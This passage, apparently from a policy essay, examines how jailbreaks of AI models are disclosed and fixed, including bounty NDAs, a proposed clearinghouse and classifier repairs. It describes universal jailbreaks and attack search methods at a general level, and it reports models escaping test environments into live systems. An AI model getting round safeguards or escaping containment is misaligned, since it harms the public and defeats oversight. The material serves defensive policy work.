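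A fix may also stop working against the jailbreak it was meant to block. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, a researcher found shortly before Anthropic's stock-market debut in November that one of these two jailbreaks worked on Claude again, with the same prompts, although the company had marked it as resolved. The researcher also complained of getting no reply. This is a secondhand report of one person's account, but it points to a gap in the usual sequence, which has no step for checking a fix a year later.

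### The clearinghouse proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to make four changes immediately. Companies should narrow their non-disclosure agreements so that people who find jailbreaks can tell governments and other affected developers. They should publish the rubric they use to grade jailbreaks, ideally with a right of appeal to an independent expert. They should keep reporting channels open all year for every serious kind of harm, whereas some bounties now run for a month or two on a single product. And they should regularly share jailbreaks and defences with one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement to do this, but outsiders can't see how much they use it.

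An independent clearinghouse modeled on CERT/CC would later take over most of the work. It would check finders' identities, accept their reports, grade the reports by one standard, and tell all the affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish with credit and pay the finder a bounty funded by the companies. It would also publish how many jailbreaks had been found in each model, how severe they were, and how long they took to fix.

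This would remove the nuisance of reporting the same flaw many times. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each organisation separately, so a finder with eight affected services has to deal with eight sets of rules and eight opinions about severity. Notifying every company at once would also have spared X from hearing a month after its competitors.

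The proposal is weaker on the deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would allow a "reasonable time to fix" but don't give a number of days. Companies would fund the bounties and help write the grading standard, so they would have some influence over what counts as reasonable. CERT/CC can't force anyone to fix anything, so its leverage comes from publishing on schedule. A clearinghouse that extended each embargo until every company was content would have no such leverage. Keeping full prompts confidential would also reduce a clearinghouse's leverage, though perhaps not by much, because an advisory saying that a company had ignored a dangerous jailbreak for 45 days would be embarrassing even without the prompts.

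Identity checks make sense for an organisation that handles material on chemical weapons, but they would put off pseudonymous finders like Pliny, who are among the people it most needs to hear from. The organisation would also hold the most dangerous working jailbreaks for every major model in one place, which would make it a target for thieves.

A clearinghouse could probably set shorter deadlines than software has used. Project Zero waits an extra 30 days so that users can install a patch, but the maker of a hosted model can change it for everybody at once. In June 2026 Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks of the government's order, though its product was off the market until the order was lifted. The argument from rediscovery favours a short embargo for a jailbreak that many people could stumble on, but a longer one for a jailbreak that took a skilled team months to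 build.

### Three companies and one calendar

Suppose Petrie sends her reports on 14 September 2026 and gives everyone 45 days. If a company doesn't engage within 15 days, she will go to a coordinator.

| Date | First company (open programme) | Second company (bounty with a non-disclosure agreement) | Third company (jailbreaks excluded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Receives her full report | Receives a request to report without signing | Sends an automatic reply |
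| 17 September | Acknowledges the report | Insists on the agreement, which she declines | Silence |
| 29 September, day 15 | Reproduces the jailbreak and rates it as serious | Gets the report from the coordinator | Gets the report from the coordinator |
| 12 October | Deploys a new classifier and agrees that she may publish on day 45 | Asks for 90 days from the coordinator's notice, until 28 December | Silence |
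| 29 October, day 45 | Blocks nearly all attempts | Is still testing a fix | Silence |

The conference deadline falls on 26 October, three days before the embargo ends. This is manageable because only reviewers see a paper when it is submitted, and publication comes months later.

The first company is the easy case. When Petrie reruns her 600 prompts, three still work. This is a good result for a classifier, and she would be right to count the flaw as fixed.

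The second company can fairly complain about the timing. It refused Petrie's terms in September, but it didn't see the method until day 15, so by 29 October it has had 30 days. A coordinator would normally look for one date that suits everyone, and might well choose 28 December. If she had signed the agreement to save time, Petrie could have lost the right to warn the others.

The software rule doesn't fit the third company. When a software maker ignores a report, the finder publishes on the due date. Customers can then at least switch the product off or block the attack themselves, but the likely victims of a jailbreak can't. If Petrie published on the due date anyway, the company would probably respond, but her method would work on its model until it did. If she waits for an answer instead, the company learns that ignoring reports is the easiest way to keep them secret.

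She can avoid some of this by publishing in stages. On the due date, she could release an advisory that names the four models and the class of jailbreak and lists which companies have acted, roughly as CERT/CC's advisory did in April 2025. This would put pressure on the third company while giving attackers little more than a hint. She could then publish the method and the code 30 days after the last fix.

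The open-weight model will never have a final fix, so a deadline can determine when the researcher publishes something, but not when she releases the code.

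## The case for withholding attack methods or limiting who sees them

A publication deadline makes sense if the danger mostly ends when the maker fixes the flaw. With some jailbreaks it doesn't, because the answers they produce stay dangerous long after the fix, and the method may never stop working completely. People who favour restriction think a finder should sometimes keep such a method secret indefinitely, or share it only with people who have passed a check or accepted conditions (restricted release). Their argument is good for the most dangerous material, but AI companies have used it to keep much more than that secret.

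### True information that does harm

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Petrie's material fits several of the types he describes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the answers that alarmed her chemist. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without the details, as a skilled attacker could with a description of her method. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. Someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of options to search through, and a warning about the most potent ones shortens the search.

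Attention hazards are a reason to doubt that publishing a jailbreak is harmless when its ingredients are already public. This reasoning is hard to apply, though, because it counts against almost any public discussion of dangerous jailbreaks, including FAR.AI's leaderboard. But Bostrom catalogued the ways information can do harm without estimating how common or serious they are, and he thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it. He also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

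The argument for caution depends more on the fact that nobody can take a publication back. If Petrie withholds her method and turns out to have been too careful, she can still publish it later, but once she publishes it, strangers have copies. This favours waiting, though not forever, when she is unsure and expects to learn something in the meantime. Waiting can also do harm that she can't undo. If criminals are already using the method, other defenders won't know what to look for while she waits.

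The imbalance is greatest for biological and chemical weapons. If a jailbreak helps someone attack a web server, the owner can usually repair it, but nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen in a week. Even a small chance of a biological or chemical attack can outweigh a large and fairly certain benefit to research.

Some methods also have no complete fix, which weakens the claim that publicity leads to repairs. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a model learns the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse from examples. Better examples sharpen the boundary, but some harmful requests will always fall on the wrong side. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on its defences without finding a universal jailbreak. The next month the UK AI Security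 Institute, a government body that tests models, developed a more powerful automated attack. In April the institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, graders may raise the rating of a jailbreak that will take a long time to block.

Keeping an attack method secret does little to protect open-weight models, since people can retrain them to stop refusing. Secrecy is most useful when a method defeats a well-defended hosted model and the company can only partly block it.

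### GPT-2 and the nine-month delay

In 2019, AI researchers argued loudly in public about restricting access to a whole model. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. It released only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released the other three in May, August and November. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explained that a staged release left time to study risks and benefits before each larger model came out.

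OpenAI did use the time. Its November announcement, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, reported what outside researchers had found. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' writing out of 10, and the average score rose from 6.07 for the second-smallest model to 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. The last increase was so small that OpenAI became more willing to release the largest model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and trained versions for four ideologies. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it couldn't know of every threat.

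Many machine-learning researchers disliked the exercise. According to a retrospective from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they suspected OpenAI of creating hype and complained that they couldn't check its results. People who worked on AI policy mostly approved. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute staged the release of a similar model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but doubted it warranted "all the fanfare".

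The lack of misuse before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 doesn't show whether withholding it was necessary, since the model could have been harmless, or dangerous but handled carefully. But anyone has been able to download the full model since then, and it is weak by today's standards, so OpenAI was probably too cautious about GPT-2 itself. Jack Clark, its policy director at the time, gave a better defence when he argued that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and somebody had to create them.

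The delay lasted because other people cooperated. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but kept it private after talking to the company and to other researchers. Talking to one another made it much more likely that every group would hold back. If five groups had each decided alone, with a 20% chance of publishing, the chance of all five holding back would have been 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

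People who find jailbreaks are harder to coordinate than people who could replicate GPT-2. Replicating the model took expertise and a lot of computing power, whereas anyone with an account can look for a jailbreak, and many who do are anonymous. Someone who withholds a method therefore can't be confident that the next person to find it will withhold it too.

### Finders, developers and governments

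A finder who withholds a method gives up credit and perhaps a publication, so the usual motive is probably a sincere wish not to hand strangers something dangerous. But finders often can't judge the danger. Petrie needed a chemist to tell her which answers mattered, and she has no way of knowing whether criminals already have her method. She also has a paper to publish. Bostrom thinks scholars are very likely to be biased in favour of their own fields, and that a society that took information hazards seriously would bring outsiders into such decisions.

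A developer knows more than outsiders about how people use its model. It can search its records for signs that people are already using an attack method, and it knows roughly how long a fix will take. It wants time to repair the product, but it also wants to avoid embarrassment. An agreement to withhold the method serves both motives, so outsiders can rarely tell which one the developer is acting on.

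A government may have intelligence about which groups are looking for weapons, and it can compare reports from companies that don't trust one another. CNAS proposes that two American bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, should receive jailbreak reports, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and "authorize public disclosure". The first three tasks would be useful whatever one thinks of secrecy, but the last could mean that researchers need official permission to publish. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people inside a culture of secrecy gain status from their access to secrets, and so tend to regard publication as a threat to national security. Officials also have a reason to refuse permission, because they will be blamed if they approve a disclosure that goes wrong, while hardly anyone will notice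 if they block one that should have gone ahead.

### Bounties that require silence

In practice the companies do most of the restricting, and they restrict biological jailbreaks by contract. OpenAI opened its first bounty for such jailbreaks in July 2025 with *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), asking for one prompt that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five biology questions in April 2026. It offered $25,000 to the first person whose prompt worked from a new chat without setting off the moderation system.

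In July OpenAI made the bounty permanent and doubled the reward. According to *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), it now covers GPT-5.6 and later models. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. People it turns away can't use its public *Safety Bug Bounty* instead, because that programme excludes jailbreaks.

Anthropic's bounty is also by invitation. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the company offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got past unreleased classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Less than a month later, Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public sites, if they related to biological threats.

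Both companies' agreements are broad. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it, forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent, so they may have to keep a jailbreak secret indefinitely after it is fixed.

Security researchers had the same dispute over ordinary software bounties several years earlier. In *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence* (2020), Schneier pointed to an investigation by the trade publication CSO in which Jonathan Leitschuh, who had found a flaw in the video-calling program Zoom, complained that bounty platforms didn't hold companies to a 90-day deadline. Some platforms even banned people for mentioning that a private bounty existed, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic announce their bounty programs.

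Katie Moussouris, a bug-bounty pioneer and one of the sharpest critics, told CSO that investors' hopes for a billion-dollar gig economy for hackers were largely to blame for the state of the business. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote her asking why anyone would accept such a contract "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", with no guarantee of a reward. Her point is that the company sets the conditions even though the finder is doing it a favour, having already done work the company needs.

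The developers' best reply is that biological jailbreaks are unlike the flaws Moussouris spent her career on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that an NDA addresses a serious risk, since a participant who published a jailbreak before it was fixed could help someone do terrible harm. They also cite Anthropic's argument that people who find jailbreaks have a reason to sell them on the black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid place to take them. The developers could even defend silence about "resolved" jailbreaks, because a classifier blocks most attempts but not all, a later model may be vulnerable again, and the same method may still work on a competitor's product.

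This is a good reason to keep the prompts, code and harmful answers secret for a long time, but a poor reason to stop a finder from ever saying that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the company took to block it. After the fix, those facts would help customers and lawmakers without helping a terrorist much. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's narrower NDA would allow a high-level account at that point, and the companies have not explained publicly why they need a broader one.

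They could say that nobody has to sign. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that a finder who won't sign has nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak. This slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic, which has an email address for jailbreak reports, although it promises a prompt reply only under a bounty program that excludes those reports.

It is also unclear whether someone who has signed may warn a second company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find that the agreements don't clearly permit it, even for a universal jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Anthropic promises never to try to restrict people who report ordinary software flaws from reporting similar flaws to other organisations, and it gives people who find cyberattack jailbreaks a similar freedom. The rule is least clear for biology, where leaving a competitor unwarned could do the most damage. The danger can justify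 keeping a method from the public, but it is also a reason to tell every company that can block it.

Participants must also accept OpenAI's judgment of whether a prompt has passed its test, and OpenAI awards smaller sums for partial success at its own discretion. Some users of Hacker News, a technology forum, objected that a person whose entry to the GPT-5.5 bounty OpenAI rejects has no recourse and is still bound to silence. A developer has an interest in deciding that a jailbreak wasn't universal. It also has a fair reason not to publish its full marking scheme, since a list of what makes an answer dangerous would help people who want to do harm. But the company doesn't have to be the only judge to preserve secrecy, because an outside biologist who signed the same NDA could hear appeals.

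### Sharing among companies and approved testers

A company that learns of a jailbreak under an NDA can still share it with other companies. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into their systems, and dangerous capabilities in their models. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security, such as strengthening their safeguards or designing better tests.

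The Forum deliberately kept the list of topics short because it thinks companies are more likely to keep taking part if the scope is narrow. It argues that firms stop being candid if they fear that a disclosure will lead to a fine or a lawsuit, or help a competitor, so it wants sharing kept separate from any legal duty to report incidents to a government. This reasoning is sensible, but it means that six companies could all know about a serious jailbreak while the public and most governments did not.

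Outsiders also have little evidence of how well the arrangement works. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, assesses AI companies, and its *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) recorded that details of the arrangement's implementation and use were unclear. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) added that members had exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks and had used the agreement to develop test datasets on dangerous biological and cyber requests. By May the Forum was reporting "concrete safety and security improvements", but it hasn't published how many jailbreaks its members shared or how quickly anyone acted on them.

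A more basic limit is that neither xAI, whose model had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests, nor DeepSeek is in the group. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies, which would help more than another agreement among companies that already take jailbreaks seriously.

Developers also decide which outsiders may work with fewer safeguards. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it exempts some users from the restrictions its weapons classifiers place on answers. It vets these users by hand, checking whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it follows Anthropic's policies and how well it protects information. In September 2026 OpenAI limited the advanced cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to users vetted through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and Google released a cybersecurity model only to "trusted defenders" through one called Fairwind. *Policy Pulse* (2026),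 a bulletin on security research from disclose.io, objected that neither company had published its eligibility criteria, and that such programmes exclude independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software.

The complaint is fair, because a company could publish general criteria without telling impostors exactly which documents to forge. But some limits on testers have little to do with publication. In July, Anthropic's models escaped from test environments and got into the live systems of three organisations. Anthropic paused outside cyber testing of unreleased models for several weeks. Outsiders who test such models with reduced safeguards must now use a sealed environment with no internet access by default.

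### What Petrie would keep back

On this view, Petrie should still send her full report to all four developers. She should show the answers that worried the chemist to a government specialist, if one will look at them, and then delete her own copies. Her paper could name the models and the class of jailbreak, and report how many of the 600 prompts succeeded. She would keep the prompts, the detailed method and the code in an encrypted file, and share them only with established researchers who accept her conditions. Her students would practise on attacks that companies have already blocked.

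Supporters of restriction would disagree about the second company's bounty. Those who trust developers to judge the danger would tell her to sign the agreement, while those who trust the finder would tell her to keep the secret on her own terms. The second is better advice here, because the agreement could stop her from warning the other developers. If she wants the money, she should report to the other three developers first and ask the company for written permission to discuss the jailbreak with them and with governments. If the company refuses, she can report without being paid.

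A researcher who withholds a method should also set a date, perhaps a year away, to reconsider. By then someone else may have published a similar method, in which case withholding hers would protect very little. Or the method may no longer work on hosted models, only on open-weight copies. In either case, she could publish the method and withhold the harmful answers it produced.

The third company is harder to deal with because it has ignored her report and now faces no deadline. She can say publicly that it hasn't replied, and she can give the full details to a government agency, which may get an answer.

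## Whether disclosure gets flaws fixed

The third company will probably keep ignoring Petrie's report unless it has a reason to act. Supporters of full disclosure expect publicity to provide that reason, while supporters of coordinated disclosure expect a deadline to provide it. Both assume that a company that wants to fix a flaw can, which is usually true of software but only sometimes true of AI models.

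### What deadlines did for software

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang used records of software flaws from 2001 to 2003 to compare how long makers took to patch publicly known flaws and flaws that only the maker knew about. They concluded that disclosure speeds up patches.

A blogger's reanalysis of their data, The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), shows that severity complicates the comparison. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones, probably because finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and makers fix those first. After fitting a statistical model that allows for severity, the blogger concluded that privately reported flaws took about 35% longer to patch on average. The difference was about 90% for minor flaws and 13% for severe ones.

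This is weak support for publicity. The model fits the data poorly, and a revised version changed the average from 35% to 63%. The blogger may also have read the result backwards. This type of model estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so its positive figure for private flaws would normally mean that makers patched them sooner. On either reading, secrecy made the least difference to severe flaws, which makers apparently hurry to fix whether or not the public knows about them.

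Project Zero's experience is more persuasive. Google's researchers had let makers choose the publication date for over a decade, and Project Zero (2019) recalls that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team then set a 90-day deadline. Between February 2015, when it began to allow a 14-day extension, and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. The team published the other 60, about 3%, without a patch. One maker became 40% faster at fixing flaws over seven years.

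This before-and-after comparison has no control group, and Project Zero gives no average for the earlier period. Makers were probably getting better at security anyway. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, found that the average repair time fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021, even though the deadline stayed at 90 days. He warned that the samples were small and that differences in which products the team studied could have changed the average.

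Makers may also have achieved some of the improvement by delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported. Project Zero understands that some makers put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. To that extent, the deadline only changed the order in which makers fixed flaws. Schoen adds that makers may act faster for his team because they trust its reports and know that it will publish. Petrie has no such record, so her deadline would have less effect.

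Even so, fixed deadlines seem to work fairly well when a known publisher sets them. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of the team's reports, showed 57 flaws that had been reported that year and since closed. The median time to close them was 42 days. Six more flaws were overdue, five of them in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones.

### What a developer changes to stop a jailbreak

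A software patch replaces faulty code, but AI developers fixing a jailbreak have no faulty line to replace, so they change how the model or the systems around it respond to a type of request.

A developer can retrain the model, but a change that helps with harmless requests can make the model worse at refusing dangerous ones, and vice versa. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model family it released in July, shows that with the other safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.9% of harmless requests about advanced biology, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. But the share of the most dangerous requests that it handled safely fell from 95.8% to 94.3%.

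The developer can instead leave the model unchanged and add or retrain a classifier. OpenAI runs a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology or hacking and passes them to a slower model, which rates how dangerous the answer is and can block it. For two of the three GPT-5.6 models, a newer kind of classifier also monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through. On deliberately difficult test cases, the system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology material and 80.6% of the high-risk cyber material.

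The developer can instead act against the user. OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly set off its monitors, and may restrict or ban them. The jailbreak still works for everyone else, and a banned user may come back under another name. But OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and thinks an aspiring bioterrorist would need repeated help fixing problems. If OpenAI is right, a ban partway through could stop the attack.

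Banning accounts matters because classifiers miss some attempts. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the last. Someone who can try 69 times has an even chance of getting through at least once. If the company closes the account after ten attempts, the chance is below 10%.

The best-documented repair of 2026 was a classifier that Anthropic built within three weeks in June, while Fable 5 was suspended after the Amazon report. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic said, the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were very strong.

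Anthropic accepted more false alarms in routine coding but gave no figure for them, so outsiders can't tell how much less useful the model became. A developer can block nearly any technique by refusing enough legitimate work, so a success rate is incomplete without the false alarm rate.

The episode shows that a motivated developer can shut down one technique quickly. It is less useful as evidence about dangerous jailbreaks, because by Anthropic's account this one only unlocked routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The developer's motivation was also unusual, since few people who find a jailbreak can get a product taken off the market.

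### Blocking a whole class from a few examples

Blocking one technique does little good if attackers can get round the fix by changing a few words. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer who had seen just one successful example from each of six known classes of jailbreak could block others of the same class. The researchers had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests, and trained a classifier on the imitations.

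Averaged over three models, the classifier cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. The factor was more than 15 for altered versions that it had not been trained on. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Much of the reduction came from the imitations. Without them, about 12% of the attacks in the two groups combined still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when the researchers used all of them.

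Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to methods of this kind in their reply to Google, which rejects jailbreak reports partly because it thinks repairs need long-term work across disciplines. The experiment supports their view that repairs can be fast, but its conditions were easier for the defender than real ones. The researchers prepared the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker sees a refusal, changes something and tries again. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after the answer had gone out. That may be soon enough for a request about malware, but Peng and colleagues caution that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can directly cause substantial harm.

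Later research has mostly confirmed that defences can learn to stop new attacks, but can miss those they weren't trained on. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard, a classifier from Meta that anyone can download, stopped as few as 12% of attacks of a kind not included in its training. A system built to notice unfamiliar prompts and learn from them stopped all the test attacks after a median of two updates, about twice as fast as LlamaGuard with similar retraining. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) found that two fixed defences, one of them a newer version of Meta's classifier, let attacks through when the attacker revised each failed prompt. The paper proposes a defence that keeps learning from the attacks it encounters.

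So Google is probably right that nobody can quickly build a model that resists jailbreaks in general. Peng and colleagues note that a decade of work on the similar problem in image recognition brought only "limited progress". But that is a poor reason to refuse reports. If general robustness is a long way off, a developer depends more on outsiders to report particular attacks. The quick methods need at least one example to start from, and Peng and colleagues recommend responsible disclosure and bug bounties as ways to get examples early.

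### GPT-5.6 and the next jailbreak

Capable attackers kept testing GPT-5.6 after each repair. OpenAI itself attacked first, running an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a high-end AI chip. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Some jailbreaks make a model less competent, but this one barely affected the model's skill. With the safeguards running, an attacker using it completed 10% of the tasks, which fell to zero after further work on the safeguards.

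That looks like an ordinary bug that was fixed. Four private red-teaming organisations then spent over a month looking for more flaws, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model in several rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and testing again after OpenAI improved the system. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests, "often developed within hours". Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

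Unlike an ordinary attacker, the testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of the model that judges dangerous answers, and the classifiers' verdicts as they arrived. An attacker without this access would presumably need much longer, though nobody has published how much longer. More importantly, the testers succeeded in every round, even after OpenAI had responded to their earlier reports.

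It is also unclear how well the last repairs held, because OpenAI's account does not mention the institute retesting the final version. Earlier, after the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in April, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem stopped the institute from checking the result, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Other software also has a steady supply of similar flaws. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero had 30 reports open about the way Apple's software handles images, and nobody concludes that reporting them is pointless. Each patch removes one way in, and the next flaw usually takes skilled work to find. The worry with jailbreaks is that the next one may be a small variation on the last and take an afternoon to find. The main question the GPT-5.6 tests leave open is whether this is true for ordinary attackers.

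Besides blocking individual jailbreaks, OpenAI set the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol to block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and it let users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. This resembles a software maker redesigning a weak component after patching it too often. The drawback, as it was for Anthropic in June, is more trouble for people doing legitimate work.

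### Open-weight models

With ordinary software, unlike a hosted model, users have to install the patch, and Willis (2025), of Project Zero, argues that a flaw isn't fixed for them until they do. This can take a long time when one company's code is part of another's product, as with the chips and drivers in a phone. Project Zero's list gives the date a fix first reached a user's device as "unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed flaws.

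With an open-weight model, this last step may never happen, because people who downloaded the model to misuse it have no reason to install a safer version. A deadline therefore pressures the developer to do something it cannot do.

Reporting a jailbreak in an open-weight model can still help in two ways. Companies that host the model can put a classifier in front of it, though this safeguard would apply only to their own customers. The developer can also train the next version to resist the technique, but developers don't always do so, as FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed.

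Most of the useful testing for these models has to come before release. After release, a report about existing copies helps people decide whether to use the model or trust the next one.

### Which jailbreaks behave like software flaws

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary software flaws. In 2026 the security company Wiz found that a malicious code repository could mislead people using AI coding assistants into approving changes to files outside their project. The weakness was in the programs around the models. Wiz told six makers, and their responses were mixed, as security coordinators would expect. *Policy Pulse* reported that by July Amazon, Cursor and Google had fixed the flaw and two others were still working on it. Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability, though it had already added a warning of its own.

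A jailbreak is much like a software flaw when it depends on a recognisable technique, works on a hosted model, and gives an attacker something useful only after many exchanges. The developer can build a classifier from a few examples, and account bans can stop much of what it misses. The technique in the Amazon report fits this description, and most narrow jailbreaks for cyberattacks probably do too.

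The argument that disclosure gets flaws fixed applies less well to universal jailbreaks on hosted models. Developers do block the ones they hear about, so reporting them is worthwhile, but a close variant may already work. The argument is weaker still for biological and chemical jailbreaks if one complete answer is enough to cause harm, because blocking 99% of attempts would still leave a real danger. The size of that danger depends largely on whether one answer is enough, and OpenAI thinks it usually isn't.

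When Petrie retested the first company's system after the fix, only three of her 600 prompts still worked. But the company had seen all 600 in her report, so the result is weak evidence that the fix works more generally. A better test would use new prompts written with the same method after the fix, preferably by someone trying to get around it.

Nobody has shown that deadlines make AI developers fix flaws faster, because no developer publishes the dates needed to check. The quickest repairs of 2026 followed a government order and reports from a government institute with special access. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure also explains why Anthropic has an open reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks and a closed one for biology. These cases suggest that outside pressure can work, but the pressure came from the US government, and a lecturer's conference paper may not have the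 same effect.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the time taken to fix jailbreaks to be published for each model, and Project Zero's list shows that this can be done without revealing technical details. A jailbreak list would need more columns than Project Zero's. Besides the dates of the report and the first fix, it should give the share of new variants that the fix blocks, the share it still blocks six months later, the increase in refusals of harmless requests, and whether the finder had set a deadline. A year or two of such records would make it possible to compare reports with and without deadlines and to see whether universal jailbreaks stay fixed.

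## Whether publication helps attackers

Attackers can use a published jailbreak until the company fixes it, even if that takes only two weeks, so Petrie also needs to know how much her method would add to what they can already do. Publishing does little harm if attackers already have the method. Otherwise, the harm depends on how many of them would use it and how useful the answers they got would be. Security researchers have measured some of this for software. The evidence on jailbreaks is more limited, and much of it comes from AI companies describing misuse of their own products.

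### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 give very different estimates of how often different people find the same software flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the research institute RAND, examined more than 200 exploits from one private research group, all for flaws that the software's makers hadn't known about. It estimated that outsiders find and reveal about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, used public records of more than 4,300 flaws in browsers and other popular software. It estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent finders within a year. For Android, Google's phone software, the figure reached 20% within 90 days. RAND's rate, if steady through the year, comes to only about 1.4% in 90 days.

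Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the two studies' data. RAND's group had kept flaws that it could turn into working attacks, which may be harder to find than most. Ablon and Bogart also learned of a second finder only if the flaw became public, so they missed rivals who found it and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues counted people who reported the same flaw to the same maker, often for a bounty, in products that many people were searching at once. Neither study had data on criminals. RAND's figure is therefore likely to be too low for a typical flaw, and Herr and colleagues' figure may be too high for an obscure product. Automated discovery moves the rate towards the higher figure, because people who run similar models over the same code tend to find the same flaws.

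Several groups found the PHP flaws of October 2026. According to Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, a small team of PHP's maintainers had known of the problem for two years. In August, an OpenAI-funded audit showed that attackers could exploit the flaws, and two other firms found them separately during the embargo.

Nobody has published a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks. The closest evidence is FAR.AI's experiment, which tested random combinations of mostly public techniques. By its counts, someone picking combinations at random would need about 16 tries to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none in 1,000 tries for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so with 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations are universal jailbreaks for those models. Publishing another universal jailbreak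 for Grok 4.5 therefore helps a competent attacker very little, but publishing one for Fable 5 could give them something they would struggle to find themselves.

Companies that accept jailbreak reports could measure rediscovery directly, as Herr and colleagues did for software vulnerabilities, by counting how often two people report the same jailbreak. They could then publish the rate.

### What attackers do after a software flaw becomes public

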